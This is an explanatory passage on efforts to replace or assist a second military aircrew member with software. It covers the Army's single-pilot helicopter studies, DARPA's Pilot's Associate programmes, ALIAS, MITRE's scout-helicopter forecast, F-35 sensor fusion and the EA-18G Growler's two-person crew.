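| Decide to fire | 3 s | 3 s | 3 s |
| Turn towards the target | 4 s | 4 s | 4 s |
| Hold the aim until launch | 3 s | 3 s | 3 s |
| Total | 19 s | 17 s | 21 s |

If the software detects the enemy no sooner than a copilot would, a single pilot who takes four seconds to check the detection is as fast as a two-pilot crew. A pilot who checks in two seconds has three seconds to spare, but one who takes six misses the chance to fire.

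If the software finds the enemy in one second instead of five, the pilot can spend up to eight seconds on the check before the crew of two is faster. Much of the benefit may therefore come from better sensors and detection, which a crew of two could also use.

The table also lists the steps as sequential, but people can overlap them. A pilot can start turning as soon as he hears "left", while the copilot is still describing the target. If three of the four seconds of talk overlap with the turn, the crew of two needs only 16 seconds. Software with no advantage in detection would then have to pass its check in under a second. A pilot can less easily read a display while flying, because both need his eyes, although a see-through display reduces the problem.

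In SPACES, missile attacks became harder when the pilot had to identify the other helicopter as friend or foe. If the rules require him to do this by eye, a label from the software saves no time on that step and may add the time it takes to read. He also loses time when the software makes a mistake, even if he catches it. With the values in the table, a two-second check that reveals an error and another five-second search bring the total to 22 seconds, by which time the chance has gone.

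Giving the software instructions can take even longer than checking it. Hickman and colleagues' study included an Air Force experiment in which pilots entered data while flying a simulated fighter close to the ground. An entry took an average of 5.8 seconds by hand and 6.4 seconds by voice, which was slower partly because of a delay in the speech equipment. Either would take more than a quarter of a 20-second fight, so software meant for such a fight has to be given its instructions beforehand.

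### The Army chooses two seats

While the government ran its simulations, helicopter manufacturers were studying single-pilot cockpits for the Army under a programme named Advanced Rotorcraft Technology Integration (ARTI). Some of its supporters had a result in mind from the start. Haworth and colleagues cite a 1985 article on ARTI titled "Proving the Single Pilot Thesis". Aviation Week (1987) reported in January that the contractors had largely shown that one pilot could manage flight control, navigation and communications. These successes did not include finding targets or fighting, so they covered only part of the second crew member's work. Industry tended to be more confident than government researchers.

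In March 1987 the Army still planned a single-seat version for attack and armed reconnaissance, according to GAO's *Status of the Army's Light Helicopter Family Program* (1987). But it was no longer certain that one pilot could fly the helicopter and operate its targeting systems, so it had added a two-seat attack version to the development programme. It had also lowered its expectations for several pieces of equipment that a lone pilot depended on more than a crew of two did, including the displays, the digital map and the automatic hover. In the Army's count and in SPACES, the automatic hover was one of the main things that made a single pilot look feasible.

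The Army had dropped the single-seat version by 1988. According to GAO's *Comanche Helicopter* (1992), it chose a pilot and a copilot-gunner after preliminary research in 1987 showed that the mission was too much work for one person. GAO did not name the research in its account of the decision, but SPACES may well have contributed, because Haworth and his colleagues had presented the first experiment's results in 1986. The second seat added weight and cost.

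The helicopter became the RAH-66 Comanche. By 1992 GAO put its cost at $19.1 million per aircraft, $1.4 million more than the Apache, the heavier attack helicopter it was supposed to complement at a lower price. The second seat was only part of the reason for the high cost. The Army had also given the Comanche many of the Apache's abilities and cut the number it planned to buy from 2,096 to 1,292, which spread the development costs over fewer aircraft.

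Boeing and Sikorsky built the Comanche, which first flew in January 1996. Sikorsky Archives' *Boeing Sikorsky RAH-66* describes it as capable of single-pilot operation from either seat. One crew member could therefore fly it home if the other was hit. The Army had originally wanted one pilot to be able to do the whole mission alone, which is a much higher standard.

The Defense Department cancelled the Comanche on 23 February 2004. The Army said fighting in Afghanistan and Iraq had changed its priorities, and crew size was not among its reasons. Two Comanches had flown, but the manufacturers were still adding the mission equipment in stages, and the Army had planned the main operational tests for 2007. The Army never found out how well two people could manage the finished helicopter, or whether one could have managed it alone.

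## The Pilot's Associate programmes and later helicopter assistants

In February 1986, while the Army was still deciding how many seats the LHX needed, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) started the Pilot's Associate programme with the Air Force. It aimed to develop software that would behave like a crew member and help the pilot of an advanced single-seat fighter. The Army followed in the 1990s with the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, an $80 million project for a scout-attack helicopter. By then the LHX had its second seat, and the Army's associate served a crew of two.

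Miller's *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (1999), written with Matthew Hannen of Boeing, explains how an associate differs from ordinary automation. An associate can do roughly the same range of work as a human expert. It sometimes takes the initiative but usually follows the person's lead, and it coordinates its work with whatever else is going on. A radar that finds targets automatically is not an associate, because it does one job without reference to what the crew is trying to achieve.

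### From a new radar to a new route

*Pilot's Associate* (Banks and Lizza, 1991) describes five cooperating modules: two that assess, two that plan and one that interacts with the pilot. The Army's version had a similar structure.

| Job | Pilot's Associate | Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the situation outside | Situation Assessment | Data Fusion and External Situation Assessment |
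| Monitor the aircraft | System Status | Internal Situation Assessment |
| Plan | Mission Planner and Tactics Planner | Six planners, for routes, survival, communications, sensors, attack and reconnaissance |
| Infer the pilot's intentions and choose what to display or do | Pilot-Vehicle Interface | Cockpit Information Manager |

Two contractors, Lockheed and McDonnell, built separate versions of the Pilot's Associate. Three Air Force officers, Lizza, Banks and Whelan, described the McDonnell version in AGARD's *Machine Intelligence for Aerospace Electronic Systems* (1991), the proceedings of a NATO symposium. In a demonstration planned for February 1989, a simulated jet flew at 200 feet and 450 knots (about 830 kilometres an hour) to attack a column of tanks. Soon after it crossed the front line, the search radar of an unknown missile site near its route came on.

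Situation Assessment first worked out whether the radar was searching or already tracking the aircraft, how long the pilot had before entering missile range, and how the site ranked against other threats. It also marked the parts of the planned route that the site endangered.

The System Status module had to determine what the aircraft could still do, such as whether it had enough fuel to fly a new route. In the 1989 version, it monitored only fuel. A later version also recorded whether the navigation system, sensors, weapons and countermeasures were working.

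The tactics planner then chose whether to avoid the site or evade it, based mainly on its distance. If the site was far enough away, the mission planner could rework the whole route to the target and home. If the aircraft was already in danger, the mission planner changed only the affected stretch, to get the aircraft out quickly.

The mission planner used a "danger map", which gave each point a score based on how lethal the nearby threats were and whether they had a line of sight to the aircraft. It then used a search method called A* to look for the path with the lowest total score. In an invented example, a direct route crosses six squares, four scoring 1 and two scoring 10, for a total of 24. A detour across twelve squares that each score 1 totals 12, so the planner takes the detour. The planner first ran a rough search to place waypoints, then a detailed search between them. It then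 adjusted speed and fuel so that the aircraft would still reach the target on time.

The Pilot-Vehicle Interface listed what the pilot needed to know for the tasks in progress and filled the screens in order of priority. On the way to the tanks, the software did a large part of a weapon systems officer's work in a night attack by selecting a radar map at long range, an infrared camera closer in and the missile's own sensor for the attack itself. When a second missile site appeared, just after the pilot had fired at the tanks, a large screen showed the terrain, the range of the site's missiles and the areas where the site could detect the aircraft. A warning told the pilot when the site could fire.

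The first integrated version was far too slow to use. In June 1988 it took about two hours to process one minute of simulated flight, and it covered only one of the six planned mission segments. McDonnell had designed the software for a hypothetical computer with a very large number of processors, and it ran badly on existing machines.

The 1989 version kept up with the simulation, but Lizza and his colleagues called it a "functional skeleton" and discounted their claim of real-time performance. The danger map took several minutes to calculate, so the team prepared it before the flight. The next version, scheduled for October 1990, updated the map during the flight but still lacked much of the planned software. Faster computers have since made calculation time less of an obstacle, but the team's approach to deadlines remains useful. In a separate prototype, they designed a scheduler to find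 the best answer if there was enough time and an acceptable one otherwise.

### Where the crew gives consent

Miller describes how the helicopter version handles a similar event. The crew is flying towards an area it has to scout when an unexpected enemy appears. The software activates the "actions on contact" tasks, which are to manoeuvre so as to be hard to detect, scan with the sensors and send a report.

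The software then changes each crew member's three screens to suit the situation, usually to show sensor information, a tactical map and flight information. The map zooms in on the enemy, and symbols for the threat and the area it can hit replace the route markings. If the crew decides to attack, a weapons page may replace the copilot's flight page. A window also opens with a recommended firing position and its scores on nine criteria. The software moves the window if it would cover an important enemy symbol.

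The software makes these display changes without approval, although the crew can correct them or turn the feature off. A new route, however, comes with a window in which the crew accepts it. For other tasks, the pilots can decide in advance how much consent the software needs. They might allow three ways of sending the report: the copilot does it alone, the software prepares it and the copilot approves it, or the software sends it without approval. During the flight, the software chooses among the permitted options by weighing the crew's preferences against its estimate of their workload. For example, if the copilot is busy aiming, the software might prepare the report and leave only the approval to him or her.

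Giving permission before take-off saves the time of asking during a fight. But the crew has to predict when it will want to be asked, and an arrangement that seemed sensible on the ground may not suit the fight. Miller wrote that designers may sometimes have to sacrifice the operator's autonomy for a faster reaction.

### Inferring what the pilot intends

People who have flown together can often predict each other's actions. In Taylor and Reising's *The Human-Electronic Crew* (1995), the proceedings of a workshop on human-computer teams, John Zenyuh and three colleagues who had worked on the Pilot's Associate observed that experienced crews in two-seat combat aircraft spoke relatively seldom, perhaps once every 10 to 15 seconds. They took this as evidence that each person had a working model of the other. This weakens the speed argument, because a practised crew may need only one or two exchanges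 in a 20-second fight. Software would need a comparable model of the pilot to help without constantly asking questions.

Zenyuh and his colleagues doubted that software could use psychology to model a pilot's intentions, workload and attention. In their experience, such models had been ineffective because they depended on mental states that a computer could not observe. Pilots told them they would more readily accept help triggered by visible features of the situation. At the workshop, aircrew did not object to an "electronic crewmember" as long as it never surprised them and they stayed in charge.

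The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate inferred the crew's intentions by comparing their actions with templates of known tasks. For example, its sensors could not detect rifle fire, but if the pilot swerved, swung a weapon round and made a radio call, the software matched the pattern to a crew under attack. It then activated "actions on contact" without a sensor report of an enemy.

The designers also displayed these inferences on four small illuminated buttons on each instrument panel, which showed the current phase of the mission and the most important task of the pilot, the copilot and the software. If one was wrong, a crew member could press the button and correct it. The buttons make a wrong inference easier to notice, but reading them is another task for the crew.

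A helicopter crew's intentions are harder to infer than a fighter pilot's. In Taylor and Reising's proceedings, Miller and his Honeywell colleague Victor Riley pointed out that a helicopter can slow down, stop and hover, so its crew can do tasks in many orders. They proposed tracking the crew's goals as well as their plans. If the software can infer that the crew wants to scout a valley, it can show useful information even if it cannot infer which route they plan to take.

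A second crew member adds another difficulty, because the software has to work out who is doing what and may have to pass instructions between them. Miller and Riley wanted it to distinguish the senior crew member's orders from its own suggestions. But software that follows both people's tasks can also warn them if one is about to start a task that depends on something the other hasn't finished.

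Both associates needed extensive hand-built knowledge, unlike the machine-learned assistants that later flew in jets. Engineers took about a week to develop one new tactical plan for the Pilot's Associate and had to keep several modules consistent with it. Miller and Riley reported that an experimental program cut the time to about an hour by learning from pilots' actions in a simulator. They still thought no general-purpose associate would suit everyone, because pilots and units work too differently.

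### The 1998 simulator test

In February and March 1998, eight pilots in crews of two tested the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate in a Boeing simulator in Arizona, after about 11 hours of simulator training and 14 hours in a classroom. Each crew flew 14 short scenarios and four full missions of 60 to 90 minutes. They used the associate in half the scenarios and half the missions, and flew the rest with the same advanced sensors, communications and targeting equipment but no associate. The missions were similarly complex, and some crews started with the associate while others started without it.

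This was a fair baseline because the only difference was the software that combined information, made plans and managed the displays. Many other demonstrations compare a new assistant with an old cockpit, so better sensors can account for much of the improvement.

Miller measured workload with the Task Load Index, a NASA questionnaire on which higher scores mean a heavier load.

| Average workload score | Without the associate | With the associate |
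|---|---|---|
| Overall | 57 | 46 |
| Time pressure | 62 | 46 |
| Physical demand | 54 | 40 |
| Effort | 63 | 49 |
| Frustration | 53 | 46 |

All the differences in the table except the one for frustration were statistically significant. Pilots and copilots benefited about equally. The pilots also rated themselves about half a point more effective, on a five-point scale, at tasks such as reconnaissance. But their ratings of their own performance on the workload questionnaire did not change significantly.

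Time pressure fell the most, but this is not enough to support the speed argument, because a crew can feel less hurried without acting any sooner. Miller was still analysing the objective performance data when he published these results, so they do not show whether crews with the associate found more targets or survived more often.

The pilots rated the associate's inferences as good but imperfect. On a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always), they gave it 4.15 for activating "actions on contact" when it should, slightly above "frequently". They gave it 2.40 for wrongly activating these tasks when they meant to fly on past the enemy, between "seldom" and "now and then". These ratings are the pilots' impressions, and nobody reported a count of correct and false activations. "Actions on contact" was also the only set of tasks the software had to infer in the test. A complete associate would have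 to tell many tasks apart, which would create more opportunities for error.

Three of the four display features met the team's preset standard, an average usefulness of 3.5 out of 5. Pilots corrected the displays between "seldom" and "now and then", and they had least trouble with the choice of symbols. The team decided that window placement needed to be more predictable and the map's zoom more precise. It also wanted to stop the software from treating a deliberate attack as a chance encounter. All eight pilots kept every display feature on during their full missions, although they could have turned any off. They found the four buttons of "considerable use".

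The software's developers ran this test themselves, with only eight pilots. The test also left out task allocation, the part of the design most relevant to replacing a person, because Miller's team had run out of time and money to implement it. The software therefore never chose between giving a task to the copilot, doing it with approval and doing it automatically. Because every crew had two people, the test shows that an associate can reduce a crew's workload, but not that it can replace a crew member.

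The associate then flew on an Apache. Boeing (1999) reported more than 90 flight hours by July of that year, with about 50 still to come. Ramon Lopez reported in *Flight International* that the Army planned to put it in upgraded Apaches and was considering it for the Comanche. Boeing also intended to use it in the ground station of an uncrewed combat aircraft, and possibly in the aircraft itself, where it could respond to a missile without waiting for the operator.

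Brand and Schulte (2021), in *Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews*, describe a later associate that they built into a military helicopter simulator. It estimates the crew's current and future workload and adjusts the division of tasks between people and automation accordingly. This function was missing from the 1998 test. The newer associate too supports a crew, acting as an additional, artificial member.

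### ALIAS and the Black Hawk that flies itself

DARPA's next large effort in this line, the Aircrew Labor In-Cockpit Automation System (ALIAS), is a kit for existing aircraft that mostly manages the flight path and leaves the mission to people. The reasoning, as Breaking Defense (2018) explained it, is that computers are good at the uninterrupted attention needed to avoid hitting the ground, while people are better at tactics and other ambiguous problems. The Associates had instead helped with the mission and left the pilot flying.

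In October 2018 a pilot demonstrated ALIAS in a commercial Sikorsky S-76B helicopter at Fort Eustis in Virginia. According to DARPA (2018), the helicopter adjusted its landing to avoid a vehicle and later hovered motionless for several minutes, with the pilot supervising. DARPA's stated aims included safe flight with a reduced crew.

The Army's count and the SPACES flights had already suggested that automating the flying would help a lone pilot. The count also pointed to work that ALIAS does not do, such as judging what an attack has destroyed.

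In 2022 a Black Hawk with this technology flew with nobody aboard, handling everything from pre-flight checks to landing, including simulated failures. ASDNews' *DARPA-developed autonomous helicopter technology transitions* (2026) reported in March that the Army was taking over the experimental helicopter as a flying laboratory. The Army's next task is to add mission-specific sensors and explore flying with a smaller crew or none. So the helicopter could fly itself before it had the equipment for much of the second crew member's work.

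The Army has started with simpler missions. Trimble's *U.S. Army Aviation Doubles Down On Autonomy Vision* describes a 2024 experiment in which a Black Hawk moved cargo under software control. A cargo flight can be difficult, but it does not require finding a hidden enemy or choosing a weapon. Arterburn and Polycarpe (2026) write in *Enabling Autonomy* that complex missions without a pilot also require strong perception and decision-making, which engineers are still developing on aircraft including the Army's UH-60Mx, a version of the Black Hawk.

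### MITRE's forecast for a scout helicopter without a crew

The Army asked how much of a scout crew's work software could take over. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, studied the Future Attack Reconnaissance Aircraft (FARA), a planned armed scout helicopter. Its analysts drew on development documents, academic papers, Army performance measures and interviews with air cavalry soldiers. They concluded that by 2030 full autonomy would fail to "faithfully" do more than three-quarters of the tasks they studied, and that the outlook for 2040 was not much better, according to C4ISRNET's *Future Army recon helicopter will still need pilots, study finds* (2023). They identified at least 10 high-risk and 18 medium-risk obstacles to flying without a pilot.

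The main weaknesses were in perceiving the surroundings, making decisions and working out what others intended. John Wurts, an engineer at MITRE, said a scout has to know what the commander wants to find out and what is worth reporting. A person can also become curious about something odd and adapt when the enemy does. Without a crew, the software would have to do all of this. A pilot with an assistant could make the judgements and hand over the routine work, so software may still help with a task it cannot do alone.

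MITRE's study was therefore a forecast about removing the whole crew. It did not test whether one pilot with an assistant could do the work of two, and the 2030 figure is not the share of a copilot's work that software would fail to do. The study dates from early 2023, and AI has advanced a great deal since. Major General Walter Rugen, who led the Army's work on new aircraft, said at the time that a soldier at the front would remain quicker than the computer until about 2030. He gave no timings to support this claim, which contradicts a central assumption of the speed argument.

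The Army cancelled FARA in 2024, before it could test the forecast in a finished helicopter. C4ISRNET later noted that the Army would replace it with mostly uncrewed aircraft, which people could still control from elsewhere. This reversed an earlier decision, since the Army had started FARA in 2018 after giving up a plan to rely on drones and Apaches for scouting, according to European Security & Defence's *Rising rotorcraft military vertical lift developments* (2024). The Army had already cancelled three other proposed replacements for the Kiowa Warrior scout helicopter, starting with the Comanche.

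## Crews already cut in service: the F-35 and the EA-18G

While the Army was cancelling its scout helicopters, two jets entered service with smaller crews than some of the aircraft they replaced. The F-35, a stealthy strike fighter, has one pilot and has taken over work from several two-seat aircraft. The EA-18G Growler, which jams enemy radars, has a crew of two and does the job that the EA-6B Prowler did with four. The software on both jets mostly runs the sensors and combines what they detect. Neither jet has an associate that infers the crew's intentions.

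### The two-seaters that the F-35 replaced

The US Marine Corps is replacing its F/A-18D Hornets, which carry a weapon systems officer, with single-seat F-35s. Britain retired the two-seat Tornado in 2019 and divided its work between the F-35 and the Typhoon, each with one pilot. Germany plans to divide its Tornados' work between the F-35, for nuclear strike, and a version of the Eurofighter, for electronic combat. Many of the other aircraft the F-35 replaces, such as the F-16 and the Harrier, already had one seat.

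Four Lockheed Martin engineers (Lemons, Carrington et al., 2018) wrote in *F-35 Mission Systems Design, Development, and Verification* that they wanted to return the pilot to "the role of tactician". In older fighters, they explained, the pilot spent minutes setting up radar scans and adjusting the radar's tilt, gain and refresh rate while watching several displays. Much of this is manual work, the kind that most often overloaded the lone pilot in the Army's count of the 1980s. In the F-35, software does most of it. According to SLDinfo's *The F-35 and Advanced Sensor Fusion*, the software usually commands the radar with little or no pilot involvement.

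Software is only part of the reason the F-35 needs no second crew member. With satellite-guided bombs, the pilot doesn't have to hold a laser on the target, a task that occupied the Tornado's second crew member in many attacks. F-35s also share what they detect over a data link that is hard to jam. Greg Lemons told Aviation Today (2018) that the link in effect extends one aircraft's electronics across a formation of four. Each pilot therefore gets some help from the other three pilots and their sensors.

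### How sensor fusion works

The F-35 has a radar, a system that detects other radars' signals, six infrared cameras around the airframe, a separate infrared targeting sensor, and a radio system that can query other aircraft about their identity. Sensor fusion combines their reports, and reports from other aircraft, into one track for each object. As Lemons and colleagues describe it, the software works in a loop:

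1. When a report arrives, the software decides whether it belongs to an object it already tracks or to a new one.
2. It updates the object's estimated position and velocity, and its estimate of how wrong they could be.
3. It estimates whether the object is friendly or hostile, what class of object it is and which type, and gives a confidence for each answer.
4. About once a second, it ranks the tracks and checks whether each is accurate and complete enough. If something is missing, it assigns a sensor to find it.
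5. It shows the pilot the result as a single picture.

Thomas Frey, Lockheed's chief scientist for information fusion, gave Aviation Today an example with 35 aircraft nearby. The infrared cameras might detect all of them but show only their directions. The electronic warfare system might pick up 22, and the radar might have a clear view of six. The software combines these partial views with data from other aircraft, and it can locate an object by comparing its direction from each aircraft. The pilot sees the locations and identities of all 35.

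In the fourth step, the software chooses where to look next, which a weapon systems officer would otherwise do. It gives nearby targets a high priority because the pilot will soon have to make decisions about them. The pilot can still ask it to concentrate on something else.

Simpler systems put every sensor's reports on one display without combining them. Skaff (2013), another Lockheed engineer, pointed out that this saves the pilot from looking in several places but leaves the display cluttered, because one aircraft can appear several times.

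### Two sensors and one aircraft

Suppose the radar and an infrared camera both detect an aircraft 60 kilometres away. The radar measures its distance well but its direction less well. The camera measures the direction precisely but gives no distance.

| | Bearing | Uncertainty of bearing | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | 30.0° | 1.0° | 60 km |
| Infrared camera | 30.8° | 0.2° | None |
| Combined track | 30.77° | 0.20° | 60 km |

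The software first checks whether both reports come from the same aircraft. It might accept a match if the bearings differ by less than three times their combined uncertainty, which is √(1.0² + 0.2²), or 1.02°. The limit is therefore about 3.1°. The bearings differ by 0.8°, so the software joins the reports.

It then averages the bearings, weighting each by one divided by the square of its uncertainty. The radar's weight is 1 and the camera's is 25, so the new bearing is (1 × 30.0 + 25 × 30.8) ÷ 26, or 30.77°. At 60 kilometres, an uncertainty of one degree covers about a kilometre to either side. The combined track reduces this to about 200 metres and keeps the radar's distance measurement.

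A false merge occurs when the software joins reports from two different aircraft. Suppose the radar has detected an enemy, and a friendly aircraft is flying a kilometre to one side of it. The friendly aircraft answers an electronic identification query, and because its bearing is within the limit, the software attaches the answer to the enemy's track. The pilot now sees one friendly aircraft instead of a friend and an enemy, and may turn away from the danger. If the software instead attaches an enemy radar signal to a friendly aircraft, the pilot may fire on a friend.

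A duplicate track is the reverse mistake. If a faulty alignment shifts the camera's bearing by another four degrees, the two reports differ by 4.8°, which is over the limit, so the software creates a second track and the pilot sees two aircraft where there is one. The pilot may waste time or a missile on the false one, or break off an attack because there seem to be two enemy aircraft. A wider limit would prevent some duplicates but cause more false merges.

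Fusion can encourage automation bias. A weapon systems officer who works with the separate sensors may notice that their readings conflict, but a pilot who sees only the fused symbol has less reason to suspect an error. The F-35's software attaches a confidence figure to its conclusions, but the figure can mislead after a false merge because the software calculates it as if all the evidence came from one aircraft. Pilots can ask for more information about a target, but they first have to suspect that something is wrong.

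Sharing tracks between aircraft could make errors worse. If one F-35 sent a second a track based partly on the second's own data, the second might count that data twice and treat the track as more certain than it is. Frey calls such second-hand information "rumors". Each F-35 therefore sends only what its own sensors have measured, and each receiving aircraft combines the data itself.

Designers also have to choose which objects the software should handle well. *An Open Architecture for Data Fusion* (Mitchell, 2024) describes practical fusion systems as "tightly tuned" to one aircraft's sensors and a limited range of targets. Lockheed has started to use machine learning to identify objects. *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates AI-Trained Fix For F-35 Combat ID* (Trimble) reports that an AI model aboard an F-35 resolved a deliberately confusing case in flight. Lockheed ran this demonstration itself,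 and the model helped to identify objects, not to decide what to do about them.

### What official testers found

The F-35 needed years of work on sensor-fusion errors. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) reported for 2014 that fusion was still deficient and that the infrared cameras produced many false alarms and false tracks. Lemons and colleagues confirm that duplicate tracks were a problem, and that the last few software versions of the main development programme were meant to reduce the clutter they caused.

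Public documents don't show clearly how well this worked. The F-35 finished its main operational tests in September 2023, but the report that followed in February 2024 is classified, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, which covers the year to September 2025, gives no figures for fusion errors, false alarms or pilot workload. The main problem it describes is unreliable software.

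In that year, testers wrote 17 deficiency reports about the latest software for F-35s with the older computers, six of them in the most severe category. Many of the reports were about functions that had worked in earlier versions, so an update can take away something a lone pilot has learned to depend on. The developers had planned three rounds of this software but needed at least 13. But the testers found the newest version more stable and began full operational testing of it in September 2025.

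By the end of September 2025 Lockheed had delivered 158 F-35s with the newer computers, but none of those that went to the US services was ready for combat. To make their software stable enough to fly, the programme had disabled some combat functions that older F-35s already had. GAO's review of the F-35 that month also dealt mainly with delays and costs, and found that Lockheed had delivered all 110 of its 2024 aircraft late.

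The most important finding for crew size is that F-35 pilots may have to reset unstable mission systems in flight, which DOT&E warned "could have severe consequences during combat". There is no reliable count of these resets because the maintenance system does not log them automatically and pilots have tended to under-report them. During a reset, a lone pilot has to fly, deal with the fault and keep track of the enemy with less information. A second crew member could handle the fault while the pilot flew, but could not restore a failed sensor.

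The F-35's defenders can point to its use in combat since 2018 and to a large US exercise in 2017 in which, according to Lemons and colleagues, F-35s scored 20 simulated kills for each loss. Opponents had trouble detecting the aircraft, so the score reflects stealth as well as the software and the pilot. No air force flies a two-seat F-35, so nobody can make the comparison between one pilot and two that the Army made in its simulator.

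### The crash at Eglin in May 2020

On the night of 19 May 2020, an F-35A crashed while landing at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The pilot ejected and survived, but the aircraft, worth about $176 million, burned on the runway. The Air Force's accident investigation board found a combination of causes, none of which involved an enemy or sensor fusion.

During the approach, the pilot used speed hold, which moves the throttle automatically to keep a chosen speed. The pilot had set it to 202 knots and did not turn it off, so the aircraft touched down about 50 knots too fast with its nose too low, and bounced. The pilot pulled back on the stick to raise the nose and fly away, but the flight-control software was moving the tail surfaces to push the nose down. The pilot ejected a few seconds after touchdown.

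The board named several contributing factors. The helmet display was misaligned, so its symbols did not match the runway, and this distracted the pilot at a critical moment. Fatigue impaired the pilot's thinking, and the pilot did not know enough about how the flight-control software worked.

Each of these problems made the others harder to handle. Speed hold was controlling the speed, which the pilot would otherwise have felt through the throttle, and the faulty display took up the attention needed to notice it. The automation worked as the pilot had set it. This is a quick form of the out-of-the-loop problem, because the pilot had only seconds to take over.

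A second crew member watching the instruments might have called out the speed, but could also have been tired, and two-person crews have landed too fast as well. A warning that compares the aircraft's speed with its safe landing speed would be much cheaper than a second crew member. The F-35's automatic ground-collision avoidance does not do this job, because it is designed to stop the aircraft flying into terrain. An assistant that ran only the sensors and weapons would not have helped, because it would not have been monitoring the approach. Replacing a second crew member with software therefore requires deciding which of that person's informal checks the software should also do.

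### From four seats to two in the jamming aircraft

The EA-6B carried a pilot and three electronic countermeasures officers, who detected and identified enemy radars and radios, jammed them, and could fire missiles that home in on radar signals. The EA-18G is a converted two-seat Super Hornet, so the choice of aircraft limited the crew to two. Aviation Today's *Teeth of the Growler* (2008) noted that it had less room than the EA-6B for receivers, transmitters and antennas.

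The Navy was worried about crew workload in the EA-18G from the start, according to a thesis on the cockpit's development, *Evaluation of Tactical Aircrew Workload using Advanced Cockpit Simulation* (Bahner, 2006). In 2005 DOT&E listed workload among the programme's risks because two people would have to do what four had done.

DOT&E's *EA-18G Growler* lists three main features meant to reduce the crew's workload: a new receiver, better connections with other aircraft, and linked displays. The receiver detects transmitters and helps identify and locate them. The receiver alone cannot account for the smaller crew, because the Navy had already put an earlier version in its newest EA-6Bs, which still carried four people.

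The Growler's map also does some of the sorting by grouping similar signals from the same place under one symbol, while the EA-6B's showed each detected signal separately. The officer in the back seat has four screens instead of one. The crew assigns the jammers with switches on two hand controllers instead of the EA-6B's keypad.

The Growler programme removed two seats partly by giving some of the work to the pilot. EA-6B pilots knew the mission but did little of the electronic work. In the simulated missions that Bahner describes, most Growler crews gave the missile tasks to the pilot and all the jamming to the officer in the back seat. Bahner concluded that the pilot would be as important to the mission as the officer, and would need more training in electronic warfare.

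Other work takes place before take-off or in another aircraft. Crews and intelligence staff prepare a database of the transmitters they expect to meet and plan much of the jamming in advance. A Growler crew whose missile fails can pass the target to another aircraft. The F-35 also relies on similar preparation because its electronic warfare system identifies radars from a file compiled on the ground.

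### Measuring the workload of two

Boeing first surveyed 18 EA-6B pilots and 21 countermeasures officers about their existing workload. The workload was heaviest for officers doing the front-seat tasks, who had no display of the electronic situation and had to rely on the officers behind them to describe it. This gives the speed argument some support, because having to ask for information adds to a crew member's workload, but a shared display would fix that without removing anyone.

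Pairs of pilots and officers then flew simulated missions at three stages of the Growler's design, with four to six pilots and five officers each time. At each stage they flew an easier and a harder version, with equipment failures added to increase their workload. Afterwards they rated their workload from 1 to 10 using NASA's Task Load Index, the questionnaire also used in the Army's associate test. The goal was for crews to need only minor extra effort to compensate for the design during a mission.

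In the first trials, some pilots tried to share the jamming from the front seat, but found that they looked inside the cockpit more than is normal when flying. When the missions became harder, they gave the work back to the officers in the back seat, so the officers' workload rose and the pilots' fell. A lone pilot cannot shift work to another crew member as the situation changes.

The jamming workload fell as Boeing changed the design in response to the crews' comments, but it stayed above the goal. The last of the three trials included close air support, which EA-6B crews considered their hardest mission. The Navy's programme office ruled that trial inconclusive because the simulator lacked several planned functions. Boeing added another trial, which had not taken place when Bahner finished his thesis.

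Bahner also compared the Growler ratings with the EA-6B surveys and found lower workload in the Growler on the tasks that both covered. If this is right, better design more than made up for having two fewer crew members. The comparison is weak, however, because EA-6B crews rated their work from memory, which he thought could by itself shift a result by a whole point. The Growler crews were rating a simulator that showed enemy radars without the errors and gaps of a real receiver. Their workload ratings also fell partly because they became familiar with the missions.

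### What happened in flight tests

The Navy tested the finished aircraft for 471 flight hours in 2008 and 2009. DOT&E's *EA-18G Airborne Electronic Attack (AEA) Aircraft* found that crews could do every mission except full escort against active air defences, in which the Growler flies in with the strike aircraft. The displays took too long to show the situation, and the system was too slow to assign jammers in response to a new radar. DOT&E did not expect the Navy to use the Growler this way often.

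In the mission where time was shortest, the Growler's own system contributed to the delay. This finding contradicts a premise of the speed argument, that software will do the missing crew member's share of the work in less time. Faster computers and better software can correct this, but the tests show that designers have to measure the whole system's response time rather than assume it is short.

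DOT&E recommended that the Navy minimise the crew's workload and give the pilot, who had taken on more of the mission, a situation display comparable to the EA-6B's. The testers also found that the lack of a dedicated radar warning receiver limited the crew's awareness of threats.

The Growler's built-in test, which checks the equipment for faults, also gave false alarms so often that crews could lose confidence in the jamming system, and this could affect whether they took the aircraft on a mission. Because the crew has two fewer people to investigate a warning, each false alarm takes up a larger share of its attention. New software in July 2009 seemed to fix many of these errors, and by 2011 DOT&E reported that the aircraft's reliability and ease of maintenance had notably improved.

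None of these tests compared a crew of two with a crew of four in the same aircraft. But the Growler has completely replaced the EA-6B in the Navy, which is good practical evidence that two people can do most of the work. It isn't evidence that one person could, because the Navy halved the crew but still kept a specialist in the back seat.

### Who chooses the target

Proponents of an AI assistant can fairly cite both aircraft in support of the overload argument. Air forces have let software filter and combine sensor data, and as a result have flown demanding missions with fewer people. The two aircraft offer less support for the speed argument, because people still choose the targets and weapons, and those are the decisions proponents want to speed up.

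The F-35's rules-of-engagement assistant comes closest to delegating part of such a decision. The pilot sets in advance what evidence and how much confidence the software needs to declare a track hostile, and the software checks each track against that rule. This saves the pilot from going through the evidence during a fight. Crews using the Army's associate could similarly give some permissions before take-off. The F-35 pilot still decides whether to fire, but that decision depends on the track being correct. If two aircraft are wrongly merged into one track, their combined evidence could satisfy the rule.

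Jamming is better suited to software that acts alone. A conventional jammer compares a radar's signal with a library of known radars and uses the response prepared for the match. Modern radars can change their signals in software, so a crew may meet a signal that is not in the library. Specialists on the ground may then need weeks or longer to analyse a recording of it and write a new response.

In 2012 DARPA began Adaptive Radar Countermeasures, a programme to develop software that could work out a response to an unfamiliar radar during the flight. In 2018 the Navy hired Northrop Grumman to bring machine learning to the Growler for the same purpose, in a project called Reactive Electronic Attack Measures. The software would have to detect that a signal is new, infer what the radar is doing, try a jamming technique and determine from the radar's behaviour whether it worked.

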